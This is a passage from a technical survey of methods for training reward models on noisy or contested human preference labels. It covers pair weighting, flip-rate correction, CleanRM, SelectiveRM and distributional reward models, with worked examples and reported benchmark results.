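A pair's strength is only a rough guide to its value for training. A near-tie between two proofs may teach a maths reward model more than an obvious win between two poems. In October 2026, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, proposed learning each pair's weight from its effect on the finished reward model. Their method needs a small, trusted target set of preference pairs and works as follows:

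1. Give every training pair a weight of 1 and train a reward model with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Measure the reward model's loss on the target set.
3. Calculate how that loss would change if each training pair's weight rose slightly. This quantity is called a metagradient, and computing it means differentiating through the training steps themselves.
4. Raise the weights of pairs that would lower the target loss, and reduce the others, to zero if necessary.
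5. Repeat with the new weights.

To save computing time, the researchers usually divide a training run into 10 or 20 segments and update the weights after each. Looking only one training step ahead, as some earlier methods did, gave much worse results.

The main experiment used a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 155,000 preferences from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The target set had 6,796 pairs on science, maths and coding. On a separate test set of the same kind, unweighted training gave a loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 a model would get by scoring every response the same. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. In a comparison with methods that score the training pairs and keep only the best ones, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, while the strongest selection method gave 0.619. When some of those methods kept only a small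 share of the data, the selected pairs leaned towards longer responses, which may have taught the reward model to use length as a shortcut.

A developer with trusted pairs could also train on them directly. Driss and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed number of science pairs between training and the target set. For every total they tried, holding back 250 pairs as the target set and training on the rest worked best. So learned weights improve on direct training alone, and a fairly small target set can be enough.

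The weights also helped when labels came from mixed sources. Without weights, a mixture of 45,000 human labels and 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash did no better than the human labels alone, but with learned weights the mixture gave the best result. Adding suspected bot labels to the human data hurt performance, but with learned weights, the weights on those labels fell during training and most of the lost performance came back.

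Each full round of weight updates takes at least as much computation as a training run, but the weights can be reused. Those learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In another version, a simple formula with 4,609 parameters predicts each pair's weight from numerical representations of the prompt and responses. The formula was trained on a mixture that included 45,000 human pairs, and it still helped when the researchers applied it to the full 155,000, most of which were not in its training data.

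The target can be something other than a loss on preference pairs. One test used how well the reward model's average scores ranked the chatbots that had written the responses. Over nine splits of the data, weighting raised the median correlation with the true ranking from 0.83 to 0.95. Training a reward model directly on the ranking objective worked worse than the plain loss.

Driss and colleagues did not compare their weights with strength-based weights or train policies with the resulting reward models. Their method also gives the people who label the target set a lot of influence. If those people like concise answers, a sincere preference for a detailed answer can lose weight just as a bot's label can.

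## Modelling label noise explicitly

Weights and margins change how much a label counts, but still treat its direction as correct. A developer who suspects that annotators sometimes mark the wrong response as preferred can instead build an error rate into the loss. Every pair then stays in the data, and the loss accounts for the chance that its label is reversed.

### Errors the Bradley-Terry model already expects

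The Bradley-Terry model already predicts inconsistent labels on close pairs, such as the earlier 60 to 40 split at a reward gap of 0.405. Modelling label noise explicitly helps only with errors beyond this expected inconsistency.

Suppose annotators also press the wrong key on 5% of all labels. The share of labels favouring the lower-scoring response then rises only from 40% to 41% for weak pairs with a gap of 0.405, but from 0.7% to 5.6% for obvious pairs with a gap of 5.

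Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how the label noise assumed by the Bradley-Terry model affects reward models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward for 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the response with the higher gold reward always won. In the other, the researchers drew each winner at random with its Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and measured the gold reward of the picks.

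With both noiseless and noisy labels, the best gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more data before the errors average out. Their fit describes the curve's shape, not its height, so noisy labels may still have lowered the reward at every dataset size.

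The noisy labels all came from exactly the process that the Bradley-Terry loss assumes, so they needed no noise model, even though anyone comparing the two versions would call a third of them wrong.

### A uniform flip rate and two opposite remedies

The simplest noise model gives every label the same chance ε of being reversed, whatever the pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use it to train policies and note that the approach extends to reward models. If p is the true share of annotators who prefer response A, then

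observed share for A = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which is the same model with ε = 0.05, because half of random answers are correct by chance.

Developers have two common remedies. Label smoothing gives every recorded winner a soft label of 1 − ε. Noise correction works backwards from the observed share to the true one:

p = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

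Suppose 60% of labels favour A and ε is 10%. Smoothing sets the target share to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%, which lowers the optimal reward gap from 0.41 to 0.32. Correction estimates the true share as 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which raises the gap to 0.51. Smoothing in effect adds more flips to labels that may already contain some, while correction removes the effect of the existing flips.

| Observed share for A | Plain gap | After smoothing | After correction |
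|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | Infinite |

At an observed share of 90%, correction treats all the dissent as slips, so the corrected share is 100% and no finite gap fits it. Above 90%, the corrected share would exceed 100%, a sign that the assumed flip rate is too high for that pair. The assumed rate is also too high if a developer mistakes ordinary Bradley-Terry inconsistency for flips. For example, setting ε to 33.6%, the rate of changed labels in the scaling study, would correct a true share of 66.4% to 100%.

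Noise correction comes in two forms. One is the likelihood of the noisy label:

loss = −log[(1 − ε) × σ(gap) + ε × σ(−gap)]

Chowdhury and colleagues prefer a second form, which they call unbiased:

loss = [−(1 − ε) × log σ(gap) + ε × log σ(−gap)] / (1 − 2ε)

Both forms converge to the same gap if each pair has many labels and ε is correct, but they behave very differently when each pair has only one label. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the scores apart when ε is 0.1. A negative gap means that the model currently scores the rejected response higher.

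| Gap | Plain | Smoothing | Noisy likelihood | Unbiased correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 1.12 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 0.006 | 0.13 |

With the noisy likelihood, a label that contradicts a wide reward gap produces almost no gradient. With smoothing and ε = 0.1, training on a single label widens the gap if it is below 2.20 and narrows it if it is above. The unbiased loss always has a larger gradient than the plain loss. Its magnitude never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 for the same ε, so a model that can memorise individual labels will widen the gap without limit.

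The case for the unbiased loss rests on its average. Write L(gap) for the plain loss, and suppose the clean label favours A. The noisy label favours A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaging the corrected loss over those two outcomes cancels the L(−gap) terms and leaves

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) × L(gap) = L(gap)

So the noisy data give the clean loss on average, but the noise adds variance equal to ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² times the squared gap. Raising ε from 10% to 40% multiplies this variance by about 43.

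Chowdhury and colleagues also show that label smoothing came to look like a form of noise correction because it is an upper bound on the noisy-likelihood loss. But the bound and the loss reach their minimums at different gaps, 0.32 and 0.51 respectively in the example above. Smoothing is better understood as protection against memorising single labels. Correction makes sense when a developer has good evidence of a particular flip rate and enough similar pairs to average over.

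A direct test on reward models comes from Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, who flipped labels at random in three training datasets. They measured accuracy on RewardBench for all three and on held-out pairs from the same source for two of them. These are the averages of the five results, with the unbiased loss as the correction:

| Labels flipped | Plain | Smoothing | Correction |
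|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 62.3% |

Two remedies that move the score gap in opposite directions gave nearly the same accuracy once the labels contained flips. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and neither remedy changes the sign of the best gap while ε is below one half and the observed share lies between ε and 1 − ε. Comparing accuracy therefore gives little evidence about which gap is right.

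### How much noise extra data can absorb

Flipped labels make a preference look weaker than it is. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the true share is 10 points above an even split, and a flip rate of ε reduces that lead to (1 − 2ε) × 10 points. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect the lead equally reliably. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

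The same factor appears in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025), which gives a theory of policies trained with DPO and two related losses. The paper models mislabelled and uncertain pairs separately, flipping labels at a fixed rate for the former and drawing them from Bradley-Terry probabilities for the latter, with a parameter that moves those probabilities towards one half. The two kinds of noise have almost the same effect on how often the policy ranks new pairs correctly.

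The error rate depends more on how far apart the model's internal representations place examples with opposite preferences. When these examples form tight, well-separated clusters, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half, and more data moves that threshold closer to one half. When the clusters overlap, the error rate starts to rise at a much lower flip rate. Im and Li checked this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about an AI's behaviour, one well separated and one poorly separated. Accuracy began to fall at a higher flip rate on the well-separated set.

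They suggest measuring the separation before choosing a loss, and using noise-aware methods only where it is poor. A developer could run the same check on a reward model's representations, although the theorem doesn't cover reward models. They also expect the result to hold when each example has its own flip rate, with the average rate replacing ε. But the average can hide a high flip rate on particular subjects. If annotators misjudge most pairs about a technical subject, more of their labels will only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

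### Why labels alone cannot separate errors from indifference

Because a uniform flip rate ε applies to every pair, the most obvious pairs put an upper limit on it. Agreement can be at most 1 − ε, so if annotators agree on 97% of labels for these pairs, ε can be no higher than 3%. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates error rates from noisy labels alone, assuming that the rates depend on the true class but not on the item. For preference pairs, the classes would be "first response better" and "second response better", so this approach could allow for annotators who favour whichever response they see first. The paper describes the assumption as standard and reports that it has worked in practice even where noise may vary between items.

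For preference data, the assumption is hard to believe. People make more mistakes on long answers, unfamiliar subjects and confusing prompts. But once each pair has its own flip rate, one observed share has to determine two unknowns. An observed share of 60% fits all of these:

| Flip rate for this pair | True share for A | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 66.7% | 0.69 |
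| 30% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 40% | 100% | Infinite |

Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the 60% share more precise, but it doesn't rule out any row of the table. If the observed share is 50%, the labels are consistent with either complete indifference between the two responses or one response being clearly better but annotators labelling at random.

Separating indifference from labelling error requires an extra assumption. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on image recognition, assumes that similar items have similar error rates. This makes the estimates more stable, but pairs whose two responses are almost equally good may well resemble other such pairs, in which case indifference and error still can't be separated.

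*InstanT* (2023), on learning from partly labelled data, proves that three informative noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify that item's error rates. The labels must share a single true answer, so labels from three annotators with different tastes don't qualify. Asking the same person three times comes closer. Suppose 1,000 people each compare A with B three times, far enough apart to forget their earlier answers, and 60% of all the answers favour A. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, everyone gives the same answer all three times. If everyone prefers A but answers wrongly 40% of the time, only 28% of people are expected to be consistent. The same is true if everyone is nearly indifferent and chooses A with probability 0.6. Repeating the question therefore doesn't show whether an annotator is careless or undecided.

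Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to predict each pair's flip rate from its features, mainly for policies trained with DPO. The features are the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is to the model, and their rewards, including the size of the gap between them. The predicted rate goes into the noisy-likelihood loss, and training alternates between updating the flip-rate model and the policy. A pair with a predicted rate of 50% has no influence, and above 50% training favours the rejected response.

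Xu and colleagues guarantee good results only if the flip rates are accurate. They describe a flip rate of 50% as a sign that a pair is inherently ambiguous, and they welcome the automatic removal of such pairs. But if annotators label an ambiguous pair honestly, its flip rate is zero, and the true share who prefer either response is near 50%. Discarding the pair treats their indifference as error and removes labels that would have pulled the reward gap towards zero.

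### CleanRM and a small trusted set

The missing information has to come from somewhere other than the noisy labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes taking it from a small set of trusted labels, which a developer might get from experts or repeated annotation. CleanRM uses feedback on single responses, such as likes or dislikes, and leaves pairwise comparisons to future work.

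Each response x has a true label of 1 (good) or 0 (bad) and its own two error rates. If x is good, μ(x) is the chance that it is labelled 0. If x is bad, ν(x) is the chance that it is labelled 1.

In the first stage, a small network predicts both rates for every response. The method uses them to undo the noise in the recorded label r:

recovered label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 1.14 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.29. Neither is a possible label, but the corrected values average to the true label. A good response is recorded as 1 nine times in ten, so its corrected average is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. For a bad response, the corrected average is 0.

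To train the network, CleanRM matches the recovered labels with the trusted ones by optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for matching two examples is higher when their labels differ or when the language model represents their texts differently. Training adjusts the network's error rates to minimise the total penalty.

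The second stage trains the reward model with a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the ordinary losses for labels of 1 and 0, the corrected losses are

for a recorded 1: [(1 − ν) × ℓ₁ − μ × ℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

for a recorded 0: [(1 − μ) × ℓ₀ − ν × ℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

When μ and ν both equal ε, this has the same form as the unbiased correction for pairs. The proof follows the same steps. For a good response, the first loss applies with probability 1 − μ and the second with probability μ. The ℓ₀ terms cancel, and the coefficient on ℓ₁ is [(1 − μ)(1 − ν) − μν]/(1 − μ − ν) = 1. The result requires μ + ν < 1 and, more importantly, that μ and ν are the true rates.

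It isn't clear that the first stage can find the true rates. Suppose half the trusted labels near a certain response are positive, and noise reverses 20% of labels in each direction. Half the noisy labels will still be positive, as if there were no noise. The local share of positive labels gives one equation for two unknown rates. Pan and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true rates, but only by assuming that the recovered labels are correct separately for the truly good and the truly bad responses. The noisy data don't show which responses are truly good or bad.

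A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the original label on every example that gets a trusted one, then measuring both error rates directly by counting how often the two labels differ in each direction. In the experiments, the trusted examples did not also have noisy labels.

### What the CleanRM experiments measured

Pan and colleagues ran the experiments on three public datasets, converting their numerical ratings into good and bad labels. They set aside 5% of the training data as the trusted set and flipped some of the remaining labels, at rates that varied from one response to the next. They did not flip any test labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test labels that each model's predictions explain. A negative R² means the model did worse than predicting the average every time.

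| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with the noisy likelihood as its loss | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the strongest of 20 other methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Replacing the individual error rates with a single rate removed 46% of the gain over plain training on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF. This supports modelling noise separately for each response, at least when the noise varies between responses, as it did here by design. CleanRM did not have the lowest average absolute error on any of the three datasets.

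The size of the gain over plain training probably doesn't carry over to ordinary reward models. Training ran for up to 600 passes over the data, stopping when results on noisy validation data no longer improved. Reward models usually train for a single pass, so the plain model had many more chances than usual to memorise bad labels. The main comparison also omits a reward model trained only on the trusted 5%, so it doesn't show how much the noisy labels added.

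The trusted set could be even smaller. On UltraFeedback, R² stayed above 0.47 at the highest flip rate with only a fifth of the trusted labels. At the lowest flip rate (5%), extra trusted labels made almost no difference.

### Leaving inconsistent labels out during training

Other methods do without error rates and determine during training which labels to ignore. In May 2026, much of the CleanRM team published SelectiveRM, which needs no trusted set. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions for similar responses. It also uses single-response feedback.

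Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen fraction of them and leaves out the worst-fitting matches, so a label that contradicts the predictions for similar responses has no influence on that training step. The fraction that worked best was about one minus the noise rate, so the developer still has to estimate that rate. In the CleanRM experiments, SelectiveRM reached an R² of 0.286, 0.458 and 0.769 on the three datasets, close to TrainRef's results, without trusted labels.

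Pan and colleagues describe their theorem as a tighter bound on the true error, but it covers only the examples that the method keeps, and a reward model also has to score responses like those left out. They acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones are, so it treats a sincere but unusual preference like a labelling mistake.

Before training, they used a standard error-finding tool to estimate the noise in public datasets, and it flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer and 39.0% of HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF figure covers 321,600 examples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they seem to have split each pair into a "good" and a "bad" response. An average response would then count as good or bad depending on the response it was paired with, which could produce a high figure even if every comparison were correct.

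Zhang, Jing and colleagues propose collaborative reward modelling, which trains two reward models at once and filters individual preference pairs. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest and passes them to the other for training, dropping 20% or 30% of the batch. The researchers expected this to work better than having each model select its own training pairs, because a model tends to keep labels that fit its existing mistakes. They also sort the data before each pass so that the pairs with the widest gaps come first.

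The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for 3-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF with random flips.

| Training method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Sorting only, no filter | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Exchange only, no sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Exchange and sorting | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

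The exchange clearly beat self-filtering. But sorting the pairs without removing any achieved about two thirds of the full method's gain at every noise level. Much of the improvement therefore has little to do with detecting wrong labels. With 40% of labels flipped, 83% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% had flipped labels, compared with 78% for a plainly trained model and 40% for random selection.

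Random flips are also easy to detect, because many of them fall on obvious pairs. A correctly labelled near-tie has a loss of about 0.69, far above that of a clear win, so the filter will start removing near-ties once it has removed the worst contradictions.

### Contested pairs have no single answer to recover

The main objection to these methods is that they look for one true preference behind each label, which a contested pair doesn't have. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues describe a pair in which one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance, and they call both appropriate. They then suppose that the true preference favours the practical response and count labels from annotators who value emotional support as noise, though nothing in those labels makes them errors.

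The flip-rate model for pairs is more flexible, because the true share of annotators who prefer a given response can be anywhere between 0 and 1. It can represent a real 60:40 split in preferences if ε counts only labelling mistakes. If a developer sets ε to 40% because 40% of labels disagree with the majority, the correction turns that split into a unanimous preference. SelectiveRM and collaborative reward modelling can produce a similar result without an explicit rate, by repeatedly leaving out labels that disagree with the general pattern.

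Defenders of noise modelling can reply that a carefully built trusted set will expose the problem. Several annotators from the original pool should judge each pair, as in the audit described earlier, and the developer should keep the original label and every answer instead of reducing them to a single verdict.

Take 200 pairs whose original labels split about 60 to 40, and have five people judge each one carefully. Leaving ties aside, the flip rate is

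ε = (careful share − original share) / (2 × careful share − 1)

If 95% of the careful judgements favour the majority's choice, ε is about 39%, and most of the original dissenting labels were errors. If only 62% do, the estimate of ε is 8%, and sampling error alone makes anything from zero to about 17% plausible. In that case, the original labels were mostly sound, and the 62% share from the careful judgements is a better training target than any corrected label.

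The reply works only if the trusted set can record disagreement. It can't if each pair is labelled by one expert, or by a language model that always picks a winner. Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest having either experts or a stronger language model re-label a random 5% of the data to estimate its noise rate. Unless several people judge each pair, that estimate will count sincere disagreement as error. When careful annotators from the original pool still disagree, there is no error to correct, and the developer needs a way to represent the disagreement.

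## Keeping disagreement, and what happens to minority views

When people sincerely disagree about a pair, the labels the developer keeps determine how much of the minority's view reaches the reward model. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer response A and 30% prefer response B on thousands of similar pairs, and that three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair. If the developer keeps every individual label, 30% of the labels favour B. If the developer keeps only each trio's majority verdict, B's share falls to 21.6%, because at least two of the three must prefer B for it to win (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, 37% of the pairs remain, and B wins 7.3% of those. If the developer drops all of these pairs, no labels remain for either response.

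The table adds the reward gap that best fits each set of labels, and how often the policy then writes B. The policy is the same as before, with β = 0.5 and a starting model equally likely to write A or B.

| Treatment | Share of labels for B | Best gap, A minus B | Policy writes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 30% | 0.85 | 16% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 1.29 | 7% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 7.3% | 2.54 | 0.6% |
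| Drop contested pairs | None | Depends on other pairs | Depends on other pairs |

Adding annotators reduces B's share further unless the developer keeps their individual labels. With five annotators per pair, the share falls to 16.3% under majority voting and to 1.4% under the unanimity filter.

### Dropping contested pairs does not make the model neutral

If a developer drops contested pairs to avoid taking sides, users will still send prompts like the ones in those pairs. The reward model will still have to score the policy's responses to them, using features it learned from uncontroversial pairs.

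For example, suppose the remaining pairs are mostly about factual questions, where the longer response wins 75% of the time because it is more complete. A reward model that learns this as a general preference for length will score longer responses 1.10 higher. It will do the same for requests for personal advice, even if 70% of people prefer short answers there and the developer dropped those pairs as contested.

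The base language model also influences a reward model's values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. The base model's biases probably matter more where a filter has removed the relevant preferences.

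### Training on every label

The obvious alternative is to train on all the individual labels. Zhang and colleagues, who listed the causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on majority labels and another on every annotator's label, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how strongly each model favoured the response it scored higher, measured as the average predicted probability that people would choose that response.

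| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Each response had someone who significantly preferred it | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

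Training on all labels made the models less confident on all pairs, including those the annotators agreed on. On MultiPref, the model trained this way was almost equally confident on agreed pairs (66.9%) and contested ones (66.3%), and it was most confident on the most sharply contested pairs. Keeping every label therefore reduced overconfidence in general, but the single-score model did not learn which pairs people disagree on.

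*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes similar overconfidence in hate-speech classifiers trained on majority labels and suggests, without testing it, that reward models behave the same way. The MultiPref results support part of that hypothesis, since majority labels raised confidence on contested pairs from 66.3% to 79.8%.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared ways of combining ratings when training policies with DPO. Participants in the United States and Germany rated the toxicity of 1,761 responses on a five-point scale, with about three ratings for each. The policies' toxicity scores, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, fell by these amounts:

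| Ratings used | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, but the policies they compared were trained on different amounts of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings in total, and raters disagreed about some 85% of the responses, so the full-agreement rule left only about 260. The fairest comparison is between the average rating and one rater's rating, since both give one value per response. Averaging did much better, although it erases the disagreement. The experiment therefore supports using everyone's ratings, but it doesn't show that the policy needs information about how raters were split. Lower toxicity also doesn't measure how well a policy serves people with minority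 preferences.

### Why a single score falls short

A single score per response can represent disagreement about one pair, since a score gap of 0.85 corresponds to a 70 to 30 split. It can fail to represent disagreement when the same people compare several responses.

The earlier example of a user who panics about a presentation can be extended to three replies, which are blunt, warm, and warm but rambling. If 60% of annotators rank them in that order, and the other 40% care most about warmth and put the blunt reply last, the blunt reply wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The warm reply always beats the rambling one.

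If the data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.55 for the warm reply, 1.24 for the blunt one and 0 for the rambling one. The model predicts that 42% of people would choose the blunt reply over the warm one, but 60% do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain this result with a theorem. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which criterion that person had in mind. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the alternatives. The warm reply wins 40% of the time against the blunt one and 100% against the rambling one,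 so its average of 70% ranks it above the blunt reply, which averages 60%.

The warm reply, the minority's favourite, ranks first here only because the data include the rambling reply. Without it, the blunt reply would win. If a filter dropped the contested pairs, only the comparison between the warm and rambling replies would remain, and the blunt reply's score would depend on unrelated data.

Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer the rambling reply to the warm one, the warm reply's average would fall to 40% and the blunt reply would come first.

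In other cases, a minority loses something it badly needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and costs everyone else 1 point. Including it would then benefit users by 1.2 points on average, but lose 80% of comparisons. Weighting by preference strength could reverse that outcome if annotators rated strength and used the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from plain comparisons alone.

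### Scores with a mean and a variance

Distributional preference learning, their proposed remedy, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here σ describes how much people or criteria differ about a response. It does not measure the model's uncertainty from having too little data, so it can stay large however much data the developer collects.

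This model can fit the three replies if the blunt reply has a mean of 2.58 and a standard deviation of 10, and the warm and rambling replies have means of 0.1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The blunt reply then beats each of the others about 60% of the time, and the warm reply almost always beats the rambling one.

A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a more flexible method. The distributions it predicts are more likely to have several peaks when annotators disagree more.

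Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions of their method on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The hidden context was therefore the instruction each annotator had received. The researchers measured the share of variation in scores that the response text explained. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on both together, so the model's scores reflected the mix of two criteria in the combined data.

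They also gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. In the rows marked "cautious", they scored each response by the first percentile of its distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model trained on both halves | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
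|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious rule, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one. The improvement came from deciding that a response should score well by both criteria.

That cautious rule suits safety, but it can hurt minorities elsewhere. In the Pell Grant example, the information has a mean value of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A bell curve with those values has a first percentile of −9, although nobody loses more than 1 point. The rule would therefore treat the minority's strong support as strong opposition. With a list of scores instead of a bell curve, the first percentile would be the correct −1, but the rule would still leave the information out.

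### Detecting contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues improved the mean-and-variance model by training it on ties and strength of preference as well as wins and losses. They treated a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They then trained the model to predict the share of annotators who gave each rating. During training, they also let the scores of the two responses rise and fall together, more so when many annotators called the pair a tie.

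Ratings help separate near-ties from contested pairs. For two responses with equal mean scores, ignoring the correlation between their scores, the model predicts that 92% of people will call a tie if the standard deviations are 0.2. If they are 1.5, it predicts 19% ties and a significant preference from 24% of people in each direction. Wins and losses alone would be split evenly in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 that predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. They measured how well each model detected contested pairs by the probability that it ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

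| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, wins and losses only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, full ratings | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
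| Classifier for scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The model trained on full ratings predicted preferences as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models, so the extra information about disagreement did not reduce accuracy. But even the best detection score, 0.648, is modest. Suppose 15% of pairs are sharply contested and the classifier's divisiveness scores follow bell curves of equal width for contested and other pairs. At that detection score, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs catches only 23% of the contested ones, and about seven in ten flagged pairs are not contested.

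These models are therefore better for choosing what people should review than for deciding automatically what to drop. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier this way on WildBench, a set of real user prompts for testing chatbots. They read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive and found that 21 involved disagreement over whether to refuse and eight were unclear.

### Ensembles that match the population's split

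Another way to represent disagreement is to train several reward models, each representing its own consistent view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each model a weight that counts toward the response it scores higher. They call the ensemble pairwise calibrated if the total weight behind each response in a pair equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

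Two models are enough to reproduce all three win rates among the three replies exactly. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the replies blunt, warm, rambling. The other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them warm, rambling, blunt.

The method needs several labels per pair but no information about who gave them. Training adds one model at a time:

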